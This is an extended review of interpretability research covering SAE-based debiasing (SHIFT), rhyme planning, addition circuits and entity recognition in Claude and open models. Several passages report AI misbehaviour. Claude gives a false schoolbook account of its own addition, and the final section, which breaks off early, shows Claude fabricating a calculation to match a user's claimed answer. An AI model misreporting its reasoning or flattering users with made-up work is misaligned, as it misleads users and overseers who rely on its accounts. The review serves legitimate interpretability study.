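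Marks and colleagues have a good reply to this. The person in the procedure judges whether each feature matters for telling professors from nurses, which requires no suspicion about gender. Almost anyone would say that "née" doesn't matter. The spurious features were also easy to spot, since 55 of the 67 features were irrelevant and many of those simply detected "she", "he" and first names. A careful reader of the list would almost certainly notice the theme. The outside raters provide some support too, since they hadn't designed the experiment but found the top features for this task easy to understand, scoring them much higher than random ones. However, the paper doesn't report whether the raters' written descriptions mentioned gender.

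To find out whether a method works, researchers need a case where they know the right answer. Without gender labels, the paper would have no results table, only a list of features that looked plausible. The paper's thousands of automatically found circuits have no known answers to check them against, and the team calls evaluating them an important open problem.

The reply is convincing for gender in these biographies, but it does not carry over easily to other signals, because gender is unusually easy to spot. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports experiments on the same model and concludes that this task doesn't need SAEs. Token-level features respond to particular words, and English biographies contain "he" or "she" in nearly every sentence. A list of the words that best separate the two classes would have taken minutes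 to make and would very likely have had both pronouns near the top. The post argues that Bias in Bios is too simple to show whether SHIFT is a good method, not that SHIFT is a bad one.

### Follow-ups with the answer in hand

Later researchers have mostly used the experiment to compare SAEs or speed up the search, and they have generally given the method more information about gender.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tested whether specialising an SAE in the subject would improve its results. They took five biographies from the dataset, retrieved 8 million tokens of similar text from a general collection, and trained the existing SAEs further on that text. Worst-group accuracy after ablation was 88.5% with the specialised SAEs and 76.0% with the general ones. After retraining, the gap shrank to half a point (89.5% against 89.0%).

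Part of the 12.5-point gain may come from using gender labels to choose features. Muhamed and colleagues ranked features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, tried ablating between 1 and 200 of them, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to the ones Marks and colleagues got by having a person judge the features. If Muhamed and colleagues took those figures from the earlier paper, the two results they compare used different selection methods.

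Another of their experiments is more relevant to discovery. They cut the general SAEs to an eighth of their width, which left many features missing, and repeated the procedure. Gender accuracy stayed at 68.2%, and accuracy for the worst group reached only 48.6%. Retraining barely helped. The classifier was still using gender, but the SAEs now lacked the features needed to remove it, even when gender labels guided the choice. A person reading such an SAE's features could remove everything that looked irrelevant and still leave much of the problem in place. After specialised training, the narrow SAEs recovered to 78.8%.

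*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, in two versions. In one, a language model takes the place of the human judge. In the other, the researchers train a probe to predict gender and ablate the features that contribute most to it. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, includes the probe method and applies it to Amazon reviews as well as biographies. The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

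$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's profession accuracy before and after ablation, and $P_{\text{balanced}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The original SHIFT result would score $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86.

This is a sensible way to compare SAEs, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it to test combinations of several SAEs. But the probe version removes the only step that could have led to a discovery. A probe for gender needs gender labels, so the procedure starts with the cause and looks for matching features. People and language models who checked the features selected for *SAEBench* found that they fitted the intended concepts well. This confirms that the procedure can find features for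 a known concept, but discovery requires identifying the concept from the features. The version with a language model as judge is closer to the original idea, and it could serve as a blind test if the judge's instructions didn't mention gender.

### Larger models

Pythia-70M is so small that its results might not hold for other models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the same experiment on two Google models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also propose CircuitLasso, a search that uses less compute and fits a sparse regression from SAE features to the profession label without intervening on the model.

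| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B: profession (%) | Gemma-2-2B: worst group (%) | Gemma-2-9B: profession (%) | Gemma-2-9B: worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.6 | 4.1 | 70.8 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1 | 86.8 | 94.7 | 91.5 |
| SHIFT | 72.8 | 43.7 | 77.1 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2 | 92.4 | 96.0 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 91.5 |
| Oracle | 95.1 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 90.5 |

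Ablation alone helped far less on Gemma-2-2B than on Pythia-70M, where it provided most of the improvement. It lowered gender accuracy to 51.6%, so the classifier had more or less stopped using gender, but accuracy on the worst group was still only 43.7%. If Yin and colleagues measured gender accuracy as Marks and colleagues did, the earlier arithmetic implies that one of the two groups that break the pattern scored about 44% and the other about 99%. The most likely explanation is that ablation made the classifier favor one profession for both men and women. Retraining would correct this, and accuracy on the worst group did rise to 92.4% after retraining.

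The concept bottleneck also improves greatly with model size. On Gemma-2-9B, its worst-group accuracy is slightly higher than SHIFT's with retraining. For someone who only wants a fair classifier, a list of relevant concepts now works about as well as searching through features. The remaining reason to search is that it can reveal what the classifier was using, which neither column measures.

On Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso's search took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time people spent reading features, which is where any discovery would take place. At that step, Marks and colleagues asked whether a feature was relevant to the task, while Yin and colleagues describe manually identifying the features that correlate with gender, so their readers already knew which cause they were looking for.

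### Biases that nobody planted

In all these experiments, researchers created the link between gender and profession by selecting biographies. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) instead studies race, gender and education stereotypes that Gemma-2-9B learned in its ordinary training. The researchers looked for features behind these biases, ablated those features, and checked that the model could still recognise demographic information, for instance from a name.

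The researchers ranked features by how much each contributed to the model's output and by how strongly it correlated with the demographic attribute. Ablating the features with large contributions reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and left name recognition intact. For education, ablating the correlated features worked better, and ablating those with large contributions increased overall bias. So removing a feature can make bias worse even when the feature ranks high and seems related to the problem. The researchers noticed this because they were measuring that bias, but a SHIFT user who had not thought of education would not have been measuring it.

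Nobody planted these biases, but the researchers named race, gender and education before they searched, so this work doesn't test whether the method can find unhypothesized causes either. The closest example of an SAE revealing an unplanted spurious signal is still the full stop at the end of ChatGPT's texts, which Kantamneni and colleagues came across while examining someone else's dataset. The Alignment Forum post mentions promising results from follow-ups to SHIFT on more complex datasets, though it calls their settings still fairly toy. It also describes a harder problem on which the researchers knew of no work, separating sycophancy from correctness in a reward model (a model that scores answers during a chatbot's training). A flattering answer and a correct one can share most of their words, so a list of telltale words would be little help.

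### How to make it a test of discovery

Most of the SHIFT procedure could stay as it is. The main change would be in who knows what.

One group of researchers would prepare perhaps twenty classifiers, most of them trained on data with a planted spurious signal, different for each classifier. Some signals should be visible in single words, as gender is. Others should be spread across the text, such as a biography's length, its tone, or whether its subject wrote it. A few classifiers should have no planted signal so that the researchers can count false alarms, because readers who expect a problem will often report one even when there is none.

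A second group would know only the task. Before seeing any features, its members would write down which spurious signals they suspect, so that each finding could later be classified as expected, unmentioned, or contrary to a stated guess. They would then have a fixed amount of time with the ranked features to name the signal, if they saw one, and choose what to ablate. The first group would score the result on balanced data it had withheld. It should score naming the signal separately from repairing the classifier, given how well the concept bottleneck repairs a classifier without naming anything.

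Other readers would need to spend the same amount of time with simpler material, either the biographies themselves or a list of the words that best predict the label. For finding gender, the word list would probably work as well as the features. If the readers with features were better at finding signals that don't show up in any single word, that would be evidence for the feature search. Blind audits of language models already follow part of this design.

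A last set of classifiers could come from existing datasets in which nobody has planted a signal. The first group would not know the answer for these either, so the only way to confirm a suspected signal would be to collect new examples in which it and the correct label disagree. Twenty classifiers with 67 features each would have 1,340 features in total, which one reader could get through in a little over a working week at two minutes per feature.

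## Planning a rhyme: the team expected improvisation and found a plan

In the gender experiment, the researchers knew the right answer before they searched. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, they also had an answer in mind, but it was wrong. They gave the model the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

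The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. A model that produces one token at a time could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the ending and then picking a last word that fits both the rhyme and the subject. It could also choose the last word before it starts the line and write towards it. The team expected improvisation, in which one set of features for the rhyme and another for the meaning would together make "rabbit" the most likely word. When the team announced the results, it said it had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

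### Features on the line break

The team computed an attribution graph backwards from the word "rabbit". Many of the important features were active on the line break, which is a separate token before the second line. Features active on the "it" of "grab it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". Those rhyme features activated features for particular words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The word features then contributed to features that make the model output "rabbit" at the end of the line. Other groups of features promoted sounds within the possible endings, such as the "ab" that "grab" and "rabbit" share.

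The team chose the prompt and the output word, but it did not have to decide to look at the line break or search for "habit". "Habit" never appears in the couplet, so nobody could have learned from the text alone that it was a candidate.

However, the team had already thought of planning, because they set out to show that the model did not plan. Improvisation and planning are the two obvious ways to write a rhyming line. The graph showed that the team's guess was wrong and the main alternative was right, which is surprising, but less so than finding a cause nobody had imagined.

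### What suppression and injection can show

The team then tested the finding in Claude itself, not just in the replacement model. They had fixed their feature labels and groupings before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, "habit" became the likely ending, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing the features would have changed little if nothing later in the model used them.

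The team also injected a "green" feature from a different poem while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". The model then tended to end the line with "green", although "green" does not rhyme with "grab it". This shows that the model will use a word placed at the line break, but injection could work even in a model that never places a word there by itself. The conclusion that Claude plans therefore also depends on the suppression result.

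Next, the team tried the combined intervention at one token after another, and it changed the ending only at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere could have no effect. But if the "green" feature simply made the word "green" more likely in whatever came next, adding it in the middle of the line should have worked at least as well. It had no effect there, which suggests that later steps get the ending from the line break in particular.

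The claim that the model writes towards its ending depends on how it chooses the words leading up to that ending. The team computed a second graph, for the word "like", and found the same "rabbit" features in it. These features promoted others that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to wording that suits "habit". The team then had the model rewrite the whole line 500 times under each intervention. The line's structure changed to fit the new ending, whereas an improvised line would begin the same way whatever its last word.

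### Twenty-five more poems

To test more than one couplet, the team injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem received each word once, that is 35 out of 50, and the true rate could be from about 56% to 81% given sampling error alone.

The team reports no control rate. A control without the injection is hardly necessary, since a line that follows "The silver moon casts its gentle light" will almost never end in "rabbit" on its own. It would be more useful to know how often the injection works at other tokens across all 25 poems, or how often injecting an unrelated feature at the same strength disrupts the line. The position test checks other tokens, but only for one couplet.

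The published successes vary in quality. With "green" injected, the poem about the moon continues "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which reads like a line written to end on that word. A poem about a bot named Claude continues "who tried to be helpful and green", where the word is just stuck on the end. One of the listed "rabbit" successes ends in "hare". Either the team defined success loosely or it included the example by mistake.

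The 25-poem test used only injection, so it does not show that the model had planned anything in those poems before the team intervened. Separately, the team found features for planned words in about half the poems it examined, whereas its method usually gives insight on a quarter of prompts. The team offers two explanations for the other half: the transcoder may lack features for those words, or the model may not always plan. The paper does not establish which is right, so "about half" is neither a lower nor an upper limit on how often suppression would change the line.

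### Simpler methods on open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, and training a cross-layer transcoder is expensive, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Callum McDougall co-wrote both this paper and the Anthropic one, but the two use different models, data and methods.

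Their method needs no learned features. They collected lines of verse in ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and used 85 lines from each family to build steering vectors:

$$\mathbf{s}_{1 \to 2} = 1.5\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2 - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_1)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_1$ is the model's average activation at the end of lines from one rhyme family, and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_2$ is the average for another. Because the lines cover many subjects, most of what is specific to a single line averages out, leaving the difference between the rhymes. The team added this vector at a single token of a new poem's first line, either its last word or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line.

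In nearly all the models, steered lines ended with the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines ended with the correct one. The team used whichever layer and token worked best, so the results look somewhat better than they would if the team had chosen these in advance. In one example, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

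Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test because a new ending alone does not show that the earlier words led up to it. They removed the poem's first line and the last word of its second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every" while planning an "-ick" ending, those words alone should lead it to "trick" or a word like it more often than chance. All 23 models passed. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as normal lines led to the original one.

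They also tested planning outside verse, using questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". When they steered the models towards "whale" at the end of a question whose answer was "elephant", the models wrote "a" more often and "an" less often, so the noun must have affected the word before it. This shift appeared in all 23 models. But when a question strongly suggested one answer, steering produced the other noun far less often than a question about that noun would have. The test covers planning only one word ahead, which is much easier than planning a whole line.

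In Gemma 2 9B, the team traced the effect to two attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. It took four couplets and, at a point in the second line where the steered and unsteered versions differed, measured how strongly the model preferred the steered phrase. For a line ending in "brick", the options after "enduring" were "every trick" and, under steering towards "-ain", "sun and rain". The preference was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it, on a scale where zero means no preference. The team then turned steering off and gave only the two heads the outputs they had had under steering. The preference was 4.61, so the heads recovered

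$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} \approx 0.89$$

of the effect. Over the four couplets, the figure ranged from 59 to 93%. A large share of the effect does not always mean a changed line: in one couplet the heads recovered 66%, but the preference stayed below zero and the model still favored its original phrase. Four couplets are enough to show that this route exists in one model. Whether other models also rely on so few heads is an open question, as the team acknowledges.

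These results concern rhyme sounds, while the claim about Claude concerns particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, they could change the word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in the larger Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that larger models may be more able to plan for a specific word. The results from open models therefore confirm the weaker part of the finding, that the rhyme sound is set before the line begins.

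A sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B contains a feature that is closer to those found in Claude. It is active on words that rhyme with "night". It also tends to be active on the line break after the first line of an "-ight" couplet but not after the second, when there is no rhyme left to prepare. For a poem whose first line ended in "weep", the team steered the model with the difference between this feature and one for "-eep", and 832 of 1,000 second lines had the "-ight" rhyme. In this case, though, the researchers were already looking for rhyme.

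### Improvisation in Qwen

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders and attribution graphs to study the open Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. This is not an independent check, because Ameisen worked on the Anthropic paper and Hanna was on an Anthropic fellowship. But their results limit the original claim more than they support it.

The researchers set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning), and it must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Qwen-3 14B met both conditions on a simple task. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" made "an" more likely than "a". When the researchers set such features to zero, the model did worse on the examples that needed "an".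 Boosting these features in examples the model had got wrong made it do much better, while boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

For couplets, by contrast, the larger models' graphs show little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads carry the rhyme forward, and the model produces a rhyming word. Suppressing the near-end features cut rhyming accuracy to below 20% on couplets the larger models had originally rhymed correctly. Activating them early made these models rhyme more than two words too soon.

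This is close to the process the Anthropic team expected to find in Claude. Their guess was sensible for a language model, and it seems roughly right for Qwen-3 14B.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those of another couplet. The 8 and 14 billion parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and the wording of their second lines changed too. They then removed the last word from the original and the steered second lines and had the model complete both, still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered wording had prepared for that rhyme, the steered line should have been easier to complete, but the wording made almost no difference.

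The researchers did find some planning over short distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered the models with such features in ordinary prose, the models sometimes wrote phrases such as "a recurring dream". Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and had wording adapted to that word.

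Maar and colleagues reported backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen-3 models, so the two papers' findings seem to conflict. The difference probably lies in how much preparation each test requires. A line can pass the regeneration test if its last few words suit the rhyme, as in "sun and rain". In Gemma 2 9B, the two heads also mattered mainly towards the end of the line. A model that sets up its rhyme only near the end of the line could therefore pass the regeneration test and fail the other. In Claude, the effect on "like" is also close to the rhyme, three words before "rabbit". Lines that changed from their first word, such as the one about the meadow, are better evidence that Claude plans further ahead.

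### A plan or a different rhyme cue?

Many of the interventions on open models acted on the last word of the first line, so a changed rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model planned. If a researcher makes the model's activations on "brick" resemble those on "pain", a model that improvises will also produce a new rhyme. The intervention has changed the rhyme cue, which the model uses at the end of the next line to produce "rain".

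The objection has less force when an intervention works at the line break. The line break has no sound, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere before the second line began. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how many models use it. They took pairs of couplets whose opening lines differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model was writing a line for "fright", they replaced its activations at one token with those from the "fear" version. They then counted how often the result rhymed with "fear". These are the rates for some of their 14 models when they replaced all layers at once:

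| Model | Last word replaced (%) | Line break replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Of the 14 models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B used the line break to produce the rhyme. Its information passes from the last word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. In the other 13 models, the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme, even in the largest Qwen and Llama models, where a probe could read the coming rhyme from it. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break also strongly affected the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. At least two open models therefore resemble Claude in this respect.

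Ma and Rui do report control rates. When they replaced the last word's activations with zeros, or with activations from a sentence about the weather, the new rhyme hardly ever appeared. This rules out the possibility that any disturbance would produce the new rhyme. Their experiment is small, with five pairs of couplets and 20 samples from each. It does not test for backward planning, because they scored only the final rhyme.

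For most open models, the objection fairly describes what the interventions change. But the regeneration and article tests rule out the simplest form of improvisation, in which a model waits until the end of the line to use the cue. If models did this, steering would leave the words before the ending unchanged, but it often changes them.

They do not rule out a subtler form of improvisation. In written verse, a line that follows an "-ight" ending contains more words associated with "light" and "night" than other lines do. A model could learn this pattern and make "bathed in a golden" more likely after such a line without choosing a last word. It would pass the regeneration test because that phrase leads naturally to "light". Some would call this planning for a sound and others a habit of phrasing, and the average-difference method cannot distinguish the two.

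The suppression test in Claude can distinguish a plan from a learned link between a rhyme sound and certain phrases, at least for one couplet. The team suppressed "rabbit" and left the opening line, which ended in "grab it", unchanged. Claude ended the next line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. The rhyme cue was the same with and without the intervention, so a learned link would have produced the same line each time. Something more specific than a sound was therefore active at the line break, and the model was using it.

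The "rabbit" feature might still have represented a subject for the line rather than a choice of last word. The "green" feature is active wherever the word appears, whether or not the model is planning a poem, and Hanna and Ameisen found the same of planning features in Qwen. Labeling a feature a "planned word" therefore depends on where it is active and what it does, not on the feature alone. If injecting "rabbit" only made the model write about rabbits, the word could appear anywhere in the line. The injected word came last in 70% of cases, which suggests a planned ending, though the line that ended in "hare" looks more like a change of subject. Counting how often the injected word appeared earlier in the line would help distinguish the two readings, but the team gives figures only for endings.

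It is also unclear whether Claude keeps the rhyme only at the line break. Maar and colleagues note that the Anthropic paper does not analyse activations on the last word of the first line. In Gemma 3 27B, they stopped later tokens from attending to the last word, the line break or both. The model could still plan with access to either one and had serious trouble only when they blocked both.

### How new the idea was

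Lindsey and colleagues present their result as adding to earlier evidence of planning, some of it from game-playing models. Ma and Rui cite a 2024 study in which Jenner and colleagues found signs of learned look-ahead in a chess-playing network. Maar and colleagues list three works from 2024 that found planning representations in particular language models. These include *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* by Wu, Morris and Levine, and a study by Pochinkov and colleagues that extracted information about whole paragraphs from a model's activations.

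Hanna and Ameisen think most work of this kind doesn't provide enough evidence of planning, because a probe may predict a later word from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. They give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, but the task needs no plan. They also checked a 2025 study in which a probe predicted which animal a model would put in the next sentence of a story. The probe worked well on some models, but when they transferred the activations at the end of one prompt to another, the model switched to the first prompt's animal less than 10% of the time. They say the Anthropic paper was the first to support a claim of planning in language models with interventions on both the future word and the words leading up to it.

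A 2023 forum post on whether language models anticipate their own text had already looked at rhyme as a natural test case. It considered whether a model might pick a rhyming pair in advance and choose the words before the rhyme to fit, which is very close to what the Anthropic team later reported. It also described the alternative, that after a line ending in "true" a model simply favors words that tend to come before "you". In a poem that GPT-3 had written about an angry turtle, the second word of a rhyming pair often fitted the subject worse than the first, as one would expect if the model had not planned ahead. The post concluded that verse gave no clear evidence of anticipation, but it relied on reading poems and setting puzzles, which could not show what was active in the model at a line break.

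For the team, the finding is "contrary to a stated guess". It is one of the clearest examples because the team had guessed a specific mechanism and the graph contained a different one. For the field, planning in general was "expected", because several researchers had already suspected or reported it. Nobody seems to have predicted that a model would hold two candidate words on the line break, so that detail is "no guess stated". Lindsey and colleagues do mention earlier studies that are a partial precedent, in which models stored information about sentiment on commas and about dates on full stops.

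The later work also bears on whether the search was necessary. Average-difference steering takes little compute, and researchers were already using it before 2025, so someone could have found rhyme planning in an open model without learned features. But a person using that method must first decide to vary the rhyme, and to do so at the end of the line. Maar and colleagues took both ideas from the Anthropic paper. Their results show that a simple method can confirm the finding, but it is harder to test after the fact who would have looked there first.

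## Addition, unfamiliar names and worked-backwards answers: three findings with different degrees of surprise

The couplet about the carrot was one of about ten behaviours that Lindsey and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the one where they had most clearly guessed wrong. They began with different expectations when they used the same method to study how Claude added two numbers, declined to answer a question about a person whose name it didn't recognise, and made up a calculation to match a user's answer. In the last case, the team guessed the result in advance.

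### Two routes to 95

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude answers 95. The attribution graph matched neither of the two methods that Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, mentions a model might use. One is memorising the answers to a huge number of sums. The other is adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school.

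To label the features, the team ran 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted on a grid how active each feature was at the equals sign. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers produces a stripe. A feature for the sum produces a diagonal line, because 10+50 and 20+40 lie on the same diagonal. A feature for one particular pair produces a single point. The pattern repeats every ten squares if the feature depends only on last digits, and is blurred if it depends only on rough size.

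In the graph for 36+59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which leads to a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The team calls the features for pairs "lookup table" features because they work like entries in a memorised addition table.

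The rough path doesn't have to be very accurate. If its estimate is $r$ and the last digit is $d$, two conditions determine the answer $n$:

$$n \equiv d \pmod{10}, \qquad |n - r| < 5$$

With $r = 92$ and $d = 5$, only 95 fits, since 85 is seven away. In Claude, each path makes some answers more likely, and 95 gets support from both, though the model does not apply the rule itself. The rule still shows why the model can add without a separate carrying step. The rough total already includes the extra ten from 6+9.

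The team also asked Claude how it had got 95. Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, although the graph for this version of the question contained the same features as before. Anyone who relied on this explanation would have concluded that Claude used the schoolbook method.

### The same feature in a journal citation

Many of the examples the team read of text that activated the 6-plus-9 feature had nothing to do with arithmetic exercises. One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, with measurement periods of 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was most active where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6, and 6 plus 39 is 45. Another was a column of business costs in which $35,820 followed $26,880. The paper gives the increase as $8,970, but the two figures differ by $8,940. With either increase, the sum in thousands is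 roughly 26 plus 9.

Academic citations were relatively common among the examples. One was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features that the team recognised from its addition prompts, as well as features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

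Claude might still have memorised the year of this volume, so the team changed the lookup feature and recorded the most likely years:

| Intervention | Most likely years |
|---|---|
| None | 1995 (98.6%) |
| Suppress "6 plus 9" | 1997 (54.8%), 1993 (22.2%), 1998 (8.5%) |
| Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" | 1998 (66.6%), 1995 (18.2%), 1997 (7.2%) |

Since 9 plus 9 is 18, the replacement should produce a year ending in 8, and it did. Suppression alone removed the correct last digit but left at least 93% of the probability on years from 1992 to 1999, as expected if a separate path supplies the rough size. The test covers only one citation, and the team pushed the feature to negative values, which it would not have on ordinary text.

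Lindsey and colleagues also found something they had not expected when they gave Claude the expression "(4 + 5) * 3". The features for 4 plus 5 promote the output "9", which would be wrong here. Other features, active when a sum is about to be multiplied, lead to a feature that marks 9 as an intermediate result. Claude then reaches 27 through a lookup feature for 3 times 9. The marker feature also weakly suppresses the output "9", but most of the suppression comes from error nodes, so the graph doesn't explain what stops Claude from answering 9.

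### What researchers already knew about arithmetic

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), the study of neurons by Nikankin and colleagues, appeared five months before the Anthropic paper. It describes many neurons that each respond to some pattern in the input and promote the answers that go with it. Their combined effect produces the correct answer, a mechanism the study calls a "bag of heuristics". For example, the study assigns one neuron to results between 4 and 6. The three numbers this neuron promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", but its top ten also includes 948 and 324, which have no obvious connection to 5.

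*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), by Kantamneni and Tegmark, appeared the month before the Anthropic paper. It found that one of the mechanisms behind addition is the "Clock" algorithm, which other researchers had proposed for small networks trained on sums that wrap around like the hours on a clock face. The model represents a number as an angle and adds by rotating. On a circle divided into ten steps of 36°, the calculation for 36+59 would be

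$$36 \times 36^\circ \equiv 216^\circ, \qquad 59 \times 36^\circ \equiv 324^\circ, \qquad 216^\circ + 324^\circ = 540^\circ \equiv 180^\circ$$

and 180° is five steps, so the sum ends in 5. A circle alone can't distinguish 95 from 85. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account the numbers lie on a helix, which winds around a circle while also moving along a line, so the position along the line can represent size. This is close to the division of labour in Claude.

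The rotation and the lookup table may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. A transcoder has to represent each computation with a few active features, so it might split a smooth rotation into separate cases such as "6 plus 9" and "9 plus 9". Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether their addition features form a coherent geometric structure. If they do, the lookup table is partly a product of the transcoder.

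A mechanism that could handle last digits and size together was therefore not new either. The most original finding is that the model reuses an addition feature in citations and tables. Nothing similar appears in the Anthropic team's review of earlier work on arithmetic.

Lindsey and colleagues write that the overall structure of the addition circuits "was unexpected to us", and that the generality of the lookup features also surprised them. They do not say what they had expected. Anthropic names memorisation and the schoolbook method as possibilities but does not say that the team believed in either. Both findings are therefore graded "no guess stated", although an open statement of surprise is better evidence than silence. Nikankin reviewed an early version of the paper, so the team probably knew his work by then, but they do not say whether they knew it when they began.

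### Declining to answer about a stranger

When Claude continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, it wrote "Pickleball". But when a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him. Developers train chatbots not to make up answers, and the team looked for the mechanism this training had produced.

In the graph for the first word of the apology, features related to sport promoted naming a sport, while a stronger group, labelled "can't answer", favoured apologising. The "can't answer" features received input directly from features that are active in any chat with a user. This suggests that Claude declines by default and answers a question only when something suppresses that default. Features for unfamiliar names also promoted the apology, and they too seemed to be active by default whenever a name appears.

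The team then guessed that features for familiar people or topics suppress the "can't answer" features, and asked the same question about Michael Jordan. This time the "can't answer" features were weaker or inactive, and the graph showed "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibiting them. The search did not reveal this inhibition unaided, because the graphs leave out inactive features and someone had to think of comparing a famous name with an obscure one.

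Most of the intervention results were consistent with this account. When the team activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

In one test, activating the unfamiliar-name features in the question about Jordan should have made Claude decline, but it did not. Jordan's own features may have been strong enough to cancel the effect, or the link in the graph may be weak in Claude itself. The team describes such failures as uncommon in its case studies. The successful interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the team concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism.

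The account also helps explain an error that Claude made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the Anthropic paper, Claude declined from the start, and none of the "known answer" features were active. Activating them made it invent an answer. Claude seems to have mistaken recognising Karpathy's name for knowing his papers, though this is only one example.

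Much of this was already in print. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had used SAEs to find directions that detect whether a model recognises an athlete or a film (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They trained the SAEs on the base model, before chat training, yet the directions also affected whether the chat version declined to answer. This suggests chat training had reused an existing mechanism. The directions also disrupted attention heads that normally carry facts about a person or film to the end of the prompt. The Anthropic graphs could not have shown this disruption because they treat attention patterns as fixed.

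Lindsey and colleagues say their results corroborate these findings and add the circuits that link the features. The agreement makes the mechanism more credible because the two teams used different models and different kinds of learned features. The earlier paper is also a success for feature search. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who co-wrote it, later took part in DeepMind's decision to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

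The main finding, that recognising a name keeps Claude from declining, is "expected", both because of the earlier publication and because Lindsey and colleagues write that they expected features for famous people to inhibit the unfamiliar-name features. They did not anticipate general "known answer" features that respond to many different people, so that part is "no guess stated". The default to declining gets the same grade because Anthropic calls it "counter-intuitive" and lists it among the team's surprises, but does not say what the team had thought before.

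### A calculation that starts from the answer

In the third case, the team gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot compute directly. The user claimed to have solved the problem by hand and gotten 4. Claude wrote out its reasoning, gave the cosine as 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and arrived at 4.

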